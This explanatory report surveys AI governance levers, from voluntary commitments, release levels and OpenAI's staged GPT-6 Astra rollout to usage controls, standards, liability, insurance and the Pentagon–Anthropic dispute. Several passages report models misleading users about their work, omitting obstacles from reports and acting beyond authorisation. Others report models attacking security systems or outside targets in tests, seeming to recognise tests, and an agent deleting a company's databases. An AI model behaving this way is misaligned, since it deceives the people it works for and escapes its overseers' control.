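Governments can also ask companies for promises, which takes less time than passing a law. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing and protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looks for public evidence that each company kept them.

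The average score was just over half of the possible points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The low scores mean that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its promises. A company that scored zero on security may still protect its weights well and publish nothing about it.

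The study measured disclosure at one point in time, but safety frameworks can also weaken later. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. The group has an interest in showing that voluntary promises fail, but Anthropic's February policy does fit its description.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Unlike SB 53, the accord provides for an outside auditor, but it lacks SB 53's fine for companies that fail to follow their frameworks.

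Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to hosting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could watch a model during training and internal use, whereas an auditor who arrives shortly before release might never learn of an incident in a research cluster.

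METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI suggests this access can be valuable, since they found weaknesses that the company then had to fix. It also shows why the terms of access matter. An evaluator who can report a flaw but can't return to test the repair has to take the company's word that it worked. If the company can end the arrangement at any time, evaluators may hesitate to publish bad news.

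## Which levers act on the release and use of models?

After training a model, a developer has to decide who may use it and on what terms. The developer can change these decisions later, for example by closing an account or adding a filter, as long as the model runs only on servers the developer controls. Publishing the weights gives up that control.

### From internal use to published weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options in six levels, based on how developers released models between 2018 and 2022. The last two columns of the table partly follow from who holds the weights at each level.

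| Level | Example | Who can monitor or restrict use | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | The developer | The developer |
| Staged release | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | The developer, for stages it hasn't yet released | The developer, unless a stage includes the weights |
| Hosted access | Midjourney, through a chat service or website | The developer, which receives every request | The developer |
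| Access through an API, a connection for customers' own software | GPT-3 at its launch | The developer, any cloud firm that hosts the model, and customers within their own products | The developer |
| Downloadable weights | Meta's OPT-175B | Whoever runs a copy, and the cloud firm if they rent its servers | Nobody |
| Fully open, with training data and code | BLOOM, by a group of over 1,000 researchers | The same | Nobody, and others can try to rebuild it |

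A fully closed model can still do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Outsiders can't study such a model and may not know that it exists.

Hosted and API access are both forms of structured access. An API usually lets researchers do more than hosted access, and some developers let customers fine-tune a model through one. The developer can still track what customers do, limit how many requests they send and revoke their access.

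Staged release fits awkwardly among the six levels because it describes timing, while the others describe what people receive. A developer can stage any kind of access. It can also limit access to approved people at any level except the fully open one, but this works poorly for downloadable models because an approved person can pass on a copy. In 2022, Stability AI planned to host its image model Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

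### How OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

A model reaches the Critical level in OpenAI's safety framework if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

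By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and combined them into working attacks. Astra also scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. That score was weaker evidence because the model might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August.

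The company then separated access to the model from access to its strongest cyber functions. A small group of "alpha testers" received those functions first. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name. Approved defenders were to receive the functions next through Daybreak Blue, one of two access tiers that OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) had introduced in August.

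The more restricted version also came out in stages. Organisations in the Daybreak programme could use it from 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

This version depends partly on the model refusing harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules on cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

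1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.085 probability of success, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and other safeguards may catch what the model doesn't refuse. But because repeated attempts can raise the chance of success, a developer needs to monitor accounts as well as single requests, and treat a series of refusals as a warning sign. OpenAI makes Astra more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk, and separate programs can stop a task if the model seems to be acting without authorisation.

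These controls inconvenience honest users. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered launch frustrated users and that Sam Altman apologised. Staged access also lets a company decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that decision because it sees defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue.

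Vetted testers had only a short head start. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Sol produced a working attack in 50.5 per cent of attempts on an internal test with recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Sol costs a fifth as much to use. OpenAI tightened the default limits for both new models and acknowledged that the models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. The company therefore relied more on restricting requests than on limiting access to the stronger model.

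### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Between these two releases, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and could handle complex jobs on its own, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, continued tasks without checking with them, and used outside tools and services when this could be risky.

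*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. Jain described a trade-off between making a model respect its limits and keeping it from giving up when a task gets hard. OpenAI treated the decision to shelve the release as separate from that month's pause in training and hoped to reuse the underlying model.

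A developer can cancel a release without anyone's permission, and no user depends on the model yet. When OpenAI cancelled a release, the delay was modest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

But the developer also decides when a replacement is good enough. According to Infobae, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 shows that both versions omit obstacles from reports on their work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. In early tests they were also worse at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI adjusted what they refuse and said it was investigating the omissions. An outsider can't easily tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or whether OpenAI accepted more of the same problem.

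### Government tests and the EU's power over the market

Government institutes can provide a second opinion on whether a model is ready for release. The best-known is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers give it access to a model before release, usually under voluntary agreements. Its staff test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, then share the results with the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists AISI tests of whether Astra behaved as intended and of how well others could monitor its reasoning.

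AISI's results show why a second opinion is useful. OpenAI had modelled one of its own tests on the July break-in at Hugging Face. The test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

AISI also tested an early version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model, without being asked, attacked targets outside its task through software they relied on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. A model can evidently do well on a test based on the last incident and badly in a different situation. GPT-6.2 Astra also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, so it might behave better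 in tests than in ordinary use.

AISI can't forbid a release. Its findings on the simulated attacks became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout of Astra began.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. It can also require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk. If necessary, it can make the developer restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks the same maximum fine as for other breaches of the Act. The Commission may first open a dialogue with the developer and accept binding promises instead.

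The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. It began with the formal questions about training-data summaries and doesn't appear to have restricted any model's market access yet. If it did, the developer could still sell the model outside the EU. The Commission could order a developer to stop distributing an open-weight model, but it couldn't recover copies people had already downloaded.

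### What open weights take away

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model to run more safety tests. Sam Altman said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The company released the model that August, and since then anyone with a copy has been able to run it without an OpenAI account.

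Publishing a model's weights removes several levers at once. The developer doesn't see requests, so it can't notice a suspicious pattern or suspend a user. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Users can also remove a separate filter or retrain the model to stop refusing.

Closed models can also be misused. Goemans and colleagues cite the case of a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a hacking system around Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in autumn 2025. Unlike the developer of an open model, Anthropic could detect the activity and close the accounts.

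Some levers remain because large models need a lot of memory. If each weight takes one byte, a model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, and most users would have to rent them from a cloud firm, which could still check who the users are. But a model with 8 billion weights needs only about 8 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop, where no company can monitor it.

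The effect also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at about four months. Its 2024 report *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* found gaps of five to 22 months, depending on the test. The methods differ, but the estimates suggest that the gap has narrowed. If the four-month gap also applied to hacking, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would arrive around January 2027. That is uncertain, because a model can catch up on general tests and still be behind in one skill. The estimates also compare only models that people can use, so open models may be further behind those that developers have not released.

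Goemans and colleagues argue that safeguards on closed models work only while those models stay well ahead of open ones, since criminals could otherwise use an open model instead. Extra computing when a model is used can shrink that lead. When researchers had Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights, repeatedly combine its own attempts at an answer, it performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini on its high setting.

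Open weights also have benefits. Outsiders can retrain a model and examine its internal workings, which they usually can't do with a hosted one. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, tested what happens when an attacker has the weights of a model trained on filtered data. Solaiman also points to open-source software, where volunteers help find security flaws.

Open weights also encourage competition. Customers can move an open-weight model from one cloud firm to another, or run it on their own machines to avoid sending confidential data to the developer. The developer can't later raise the price of a copy that a customer already has.

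Solaiman warns that closed development lets a few wealthy companies, mostly in Western countries, decide how AI behaves and who benefits from it. For example, a small software project that isn't on OpenAI's list of approved defenders can't use Astra's full abilities to look for flaws in its own code, whereas it could use an equally capable open-weight model. Publishing weights only partly reduces dependence on these companies, because few groups can afford to train such a model or run a very large one. Published weights also don't reveal the training data, which is why Solaiman treats downloadable and fully open models as different levels.

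Whether a developer should publish weights therefore depends on what the model adds to the open models already available. If existing open models are equally dangerous, keeping another one closed achieves little. The case for waiting is strongest when a dangerous ability is new and defenders can use the time, for example to repair software. At the current pace, they may have only a few months.

### Controls on a model in use

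Providers of hosted models already have many ways to control how the models are used. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari uses product documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to classify 20 of these controls with the method he used for chip mechanisms. He finds that commercial technology for 15 of them is in production.

| Purpose | Technology in production | Not yet in production |
|---|---|---|
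| Monitoring | Token counts for each request; separate counts for reasoning; records of the region that served a request; customer identity and request logs | Classifying work by which parts of a model are active; measuring energy for each request |
| Verification | Signed records of reasoning and tool use; reports on capability tests; records of the sources a model consulted; visible reasoning | Certificates that a model ran in protected hardware; mathematical proofs that a particular model gave an answer; certificates for each output |
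| Enforcement | Access licences; output filters; limits on where a model runs; limits on the rate of requests; permissions for agents; isolated environments for tools; suspension and shutdown | None |

"In production" means that a major provider offers the underlying technology, though it may fall well short of what a regulator needs. For example, a provider can report the result of a capability test, but none of the four offers independent proof that the report is true.

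Providers offer output filtering in different forms. Amazon sells a filter that customers can configure, while Anthropic applies its own rules on its servers. OpenAI offers a separate checking service that customers have to call. A law that required only "output filtering" could therefore produce very different levels of protection.

Ansari also rates how well each mechanism works against 12 kinds of adversary. He combines three levels of resources with four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the model for others, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it. He rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state.

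Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a state that deploys the model itself, rating 17 inadequate and three partly effective. A state that has the weights and its own servers can turn off the filters and falsify the logs. Hardware certificates and signed records are partly effective because the state would have to compromise the secret keys or the systems behind them. Ansari also rates limits on the rate of requests partly effective, reasoning that a deployer still needs a commercial platform to reach a large scale. That rating seems too high, because a state with enough chips of its own might not need one.

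People who fine-tune a model can also defeat safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour. A separate filter or an account suspension can still work if the provider controls the platform.

Monitoring individual requests raises harder privacy questions than monitoring training runs. Ansari compares it to surveillance of communications, and it is unclear how much of this monitoring existing privacy laws allow. But countries with few large data centres have little influence over training, so rules on use may be their main lever.

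### How reliable are the ratings?

Ansari assigned the readiness ratings himself. He then asked an engineer who had not been involved in the work to rate seven randomly chosen mechanisms from written descriptions. They agreed on five. The engineer rated the other two, signed records and visible reasoning, "near-term", one step more cautious than Ansari's "deployable".

Two people may agree partly by luck, especially if both use one rating often. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

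κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements, and pₑ is the share one would expect if both people had assigned their ratings at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Ansari rated five of the seven mechanisms deployable, one near-term and one in need of research. The engineer's totals were three, three and one. The expected share of agreements is therefore

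pₑ = (5 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 7² = 19/49 ≈ 0.39.

With pₒ at 5/7, or about 0.71, kappa is 0.53, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement.

Ansari's main figure is a weighted kappa of 0.74, which counts as substantial agreement. This version weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so a two-step gap counts four times as much as a one-step gap. The two disagreements give a total penalty of 2, while random assignment would give about 7.7 on average, so kappa is 1 − 2/7.7, or 0.74. Ansari chose this version before comparing the ratings, so he is less likely to have picked it for its higher result.

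Either figure could easily change because the check covered only seven mechanisms. For example, if Ansari and the engineer had agreed on signed records, the weighted kappa would have risen to 0.87. The check gives some reason to think that another reader of the same descriptions would reach similar readiness ratings, but it doesn't test whether the descriptions are accurate. If Ansari had adopted the engineer's two stricter ratings, 13 mechanisms would count as deployable instead of 15.

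The check also didn't cover any of the 240 ratings against adversaries. The finding about state deployers therefore depends on Ansari's own judgement, though the reasoning is strong for any control that the deployer can switch off.

### When can they replace hardware controls?

Nine of the 20 mechanisms have a close counterpart in hardware or data centres. For example, token counts show how much a customer uses a model, just as a cloud firm's billing records show how much computing went into training one. Limits on request rates resemble proposals to slow chips remotely.

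Ansari argues that either control in such a pair can give a regulator comparable coverage if two conditions hold. The activity the regulator wants to control must happen mostly at the stage where the control applies, and developers must have limited ability to replace training compute with inference, or the reverse. A rule that covers only large training runs would miss capability from longer reasoning, and a control on inference alone would miss a developer that moved the work back into training.

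Three other mechanisms depend on hardware instead of replacing it. For example, a rule that a model may run only in Europe is hard to verify unless someone can confirm where the chips are. Seven mechanisms, including output filters and permissions for agents, have no hardware counterpart. The last mechanism, mathematical proof that a particular model gave an answer, needs different methods from proof of how the model was trained.

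Ansari supports the principle with a logical argument but hasn't tested it on real regulations, and he doesn't specify how much switching between training and inference is too much. By his own account, developers already gain a lot of capability from extra inference, so the second condition may not hold for the most advanced models. If it doesn't, a regulator would need controls on both training and inference for those models.

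## How do standards, liability, insurance and government purchasing steer developers?

A developer may decide not to release a model, even if no rule forbids it, because a mistake could be expensive. Courts can order the developer to pay for harm, insurers can charge more or refuse cover, and large customers can leave. All three need some idea of what counts as careful work, which technical standards can provide.

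### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A technical standard sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Committees write most standards, and committee members are usually volunteers whose employers pay for their time. In 2023 the international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible for risks and how to review them. Auditors can certify that a company follows it. The same year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

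Both documents are voluntary, but a law can reward companies that follow them. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that finds a violation through its own review and substantially follows NIST's framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards. Even without such a law, a court may treat a widely used standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

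The European Union uses a more formal method, the presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that sets out a legal requirement in technical detail. If the Commission approves the standard, it lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company may use another method but must show that it works equally well. Following the standards can also save money. A provider of biometric identification software, for example, may assess its own system if it applies them in full, but otherwise needs an outside assessor.

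The standards for the EU's AI Act came late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. The committees had to start before the legal text was final, and national delegations had to agree on each draft. The committees also couldn't simply adopt ISO's work, which mostly helps organisations manage their own risks, because the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

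In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI, partly because companies had no standards to follow. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software (a delay of 16 months), and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Slow drafting of standards can postpone a binding law, which gives those who oppose the law a reason not to hurry.

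Companies also have a large say in the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in January 2025 that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the EU's AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Such members might prefer a standard that lets each company set its own accuracy target, which would be easy to meet. But they know how the systems work, and few charities can pay someone to attend meetings for years. The Commission can write its own specifications or refuse to list a weak standard, though it would need experts to do either well.

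There is little evidence yet on whether AI standards make systems safer. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites and found that those certified under ISO's environmental standard complied better with air-pollution law than they otherwise would have. This is encouraging because the standard prescribes management procedures, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI, rather than emission limits. But compliance with air-pollution law is much easier to measure than the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon.

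### Who pays when AI causes harm?

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent harm, and it doesn't require a regulator to specify how. Under the law of negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for reasonable care in 1947. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost B is less than the expected harm it would prevent:

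B < p × L,

where p is the probability of the harm and L is its size.

Negligence is hard to prove when the evidence is on the developer's servers. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Product liability is often strict too, but the victim must still prove that the product was defective, for example because its design was unsafe or it lacked a warning.

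American courts are still working out whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for negligence and defective design.

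Other cases concern money and reputation. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google. It claims that Google's AI summaries invented a state lawsuit against it and cost it $25 million in sales in 2024, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics argues, in a report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, that the law may protect AI companies less because their models contribute to the content.

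Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. The RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish certain information. Neither has passed. A narrower California law, in effect since January 2026, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

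The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence and presume, in some cases, that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Italy has already adopted similar rules. Mondaq describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September, that provides for disclosure and a presumption of causation and lets victims sue the liable party's insurer directly.

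The EU did pass a separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) says claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Damage now includes medically recognised psychological harm. Software counts as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). Courts may presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence. A developer's liability isn't reduced because a hacker exploited a weakness in its product.

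The directive has large gaps, however. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it against OpenAI after the July break-in. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes but not for money it loses. Free software developed outside any business is exempt, though a company that builds it into a commercial product may be liable. The directive also doesn't apply to products already on the market.

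Some EU countries have not finished writing the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany has made good progress while Spain is at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed similar rules in October and expects to report in late 2027.

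Evidence that liability makes people more careful comes mostly from fields other than AI. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, 2004) found that laws limiting drivers' liability for accidents led to more deaths in US states between 1970 and 1998. A developer with lawyers and accountants may respond to liability more strongly than a driver does, but only for harm it could be made to pay for.

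### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected loss is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

The developer could remove the risk by spending $50 million a year. By Hand's test it would be careless not to. But if it has only $20 billion in assets, it can't pay more than that. Its own expected loss is

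0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million a year.

A company that cared only about its own money would therefore not spend the $50 million. A stricter standard of liability wouldn't help, because the company's assets would still limit how much it could lose. At the same probability, it would need more than $50 billion in assets before prevention made financial sense.

Compulsory insurance could change this. If the law required cover for the whole $100 billion, the insurer would charge at least $100 million a year. The developer would spend $50 million on safety to avoid that premium, provided the insurer could check the work and lowered the price in return. Smaller cover would also help. With $30 billion of insurance, the developer would pay a premium of about $30 million and face about $20 million in expected losses on its own $20 billion, which together reach the break-even point of $50 million.

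Punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, are useless after the catastrophe because the company is already bankrupt. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes applying them to smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. If the flaw also has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, compensation adds $1 million to the developer's expected cost. Punitive damages of $8 billion would add another $80 million, bringing the developer's expected cost to $101 million, the full expected harm.

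American courts would probably not allow that. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation would be $900 million and add only $9 million a year.

The government could instead require the precaution in advance. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a developer that skips it, a fine of more than $60 million would be enough. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so with the same chance of being caught, the expected fine for a single violation would be at most $500,000.

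| Rule | Developer's expected yearly cost without the precaution | Does it spend $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $20 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance for $100 billion | At least $100 million | Yes, if the insurer checks and adjusts the price |
| Punitive damages at nine times compensation | $30 million | No |
| Punitive damages of $8 billion | $101 million | Yes |
| Required precaution, $100 million fine, 50 per cent chance of detection | $70 million | Yes |

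These calculations all assume that someone knows the probability. A regulator also has to know which precaution works, while an insurer or a court can leave the developer to work that out. Managers may care about more than their company's money, and shareholders of a very valuable developer have more to lose than its current assets. Still, the example shows why liability works better for frequent, moderate harms than for rare disasters.

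### What insurers will cover

An insurer can influence a developer through premiums, exclusions (losses it refuses to cover) and conditions, such as a requirement to test a model before release. If the insurer sets premiums well, a safer company pays less. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test AI systems in simulations before selling cover, which amounts to an audit.

Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Cohen and Dehejia found that more car insurance led to more traffic deaths. Insurers try to prevent carelessness by making customers bear part of the loss and by checking their behaviour, but that works only if insurers understand the risk.

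In 2026 Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, or 0.05 per cent of the $100 billion loss in the example. The largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, told the reporters that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A law that required $30 billion of insurance would therefore stop developers from operating unless the government provided some of it or companies pooled their money. American nuclear operators pool theirs in a scheme that provides about $16 billion for an accident.

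Insurers fear losses that happen together. Suppose 10,000 companies use one model, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $10 million,

so the insurer would seldom pay more than $120 million. But if a single flaw affects every customer at once, it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of 100. The average is the same, yet the insurer needs far more money in reserve. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to AI Central, but called a failure in a widely used model a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

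Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes claims for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere for cover.

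By contrast, leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, but often with low limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). A $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Such policies may also pay nothing if there was no intruder. There was none in April 2026, for example, when a coding agent with valid access deleted the databases of PocketOS, a software company.

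Most existing insurance cover was not priced for AI. *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes research finding that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI comes from conventional policies that neither include nor exclude it. The research comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so benefits if businesses worry about gaps in their cover. Premiums that don't reflect AI risk give companies no reason to use AI more safely.

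Insurance could also support voluntary promises. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover directors for a safety problem that staff had reported internally under September's White House accord. This would give directors a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

### Government purchasing and emergency powers

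A government can put safety conditions in a contract without passing a law. For example, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the company could work on classified projects, and the Pentagon and outside cloud firms test each new version of Anthropic's Claude model before the military uses it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A developer may meet the same conditions for its other customers if one system is cheaper to run than two, but Anthropic built a separate version of Claude for national security agencies.

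A supplier can normally refuse a government contract, but the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government orders and put them ahead of other orders. A president can also declare a national emergency and restrict dealings with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. President Trump used this law for his 2021 order on checking foreign cloud customers.

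A government can use these powers for whatever aim it has. In 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, to press a developer to remove limits on how its model could be used.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or block a particular use. Despite the limits, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

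That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered a similar clause in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military operates. Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic's leaders had told negotiators that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Such a requirement would make military operations hard to plan, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in them.

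On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that these threats conflicted, because they treated Anthropic as both dangerous and essential.

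Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. Anthropic estimated that these measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of its own contract. So the Pentagon's leverage came mostly from the many companies that wanted to keep selling to it.

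Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California court temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a proper chance to respond. She also found that the law in question didn't allow Hegseth to order contractors to end all business with the company. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

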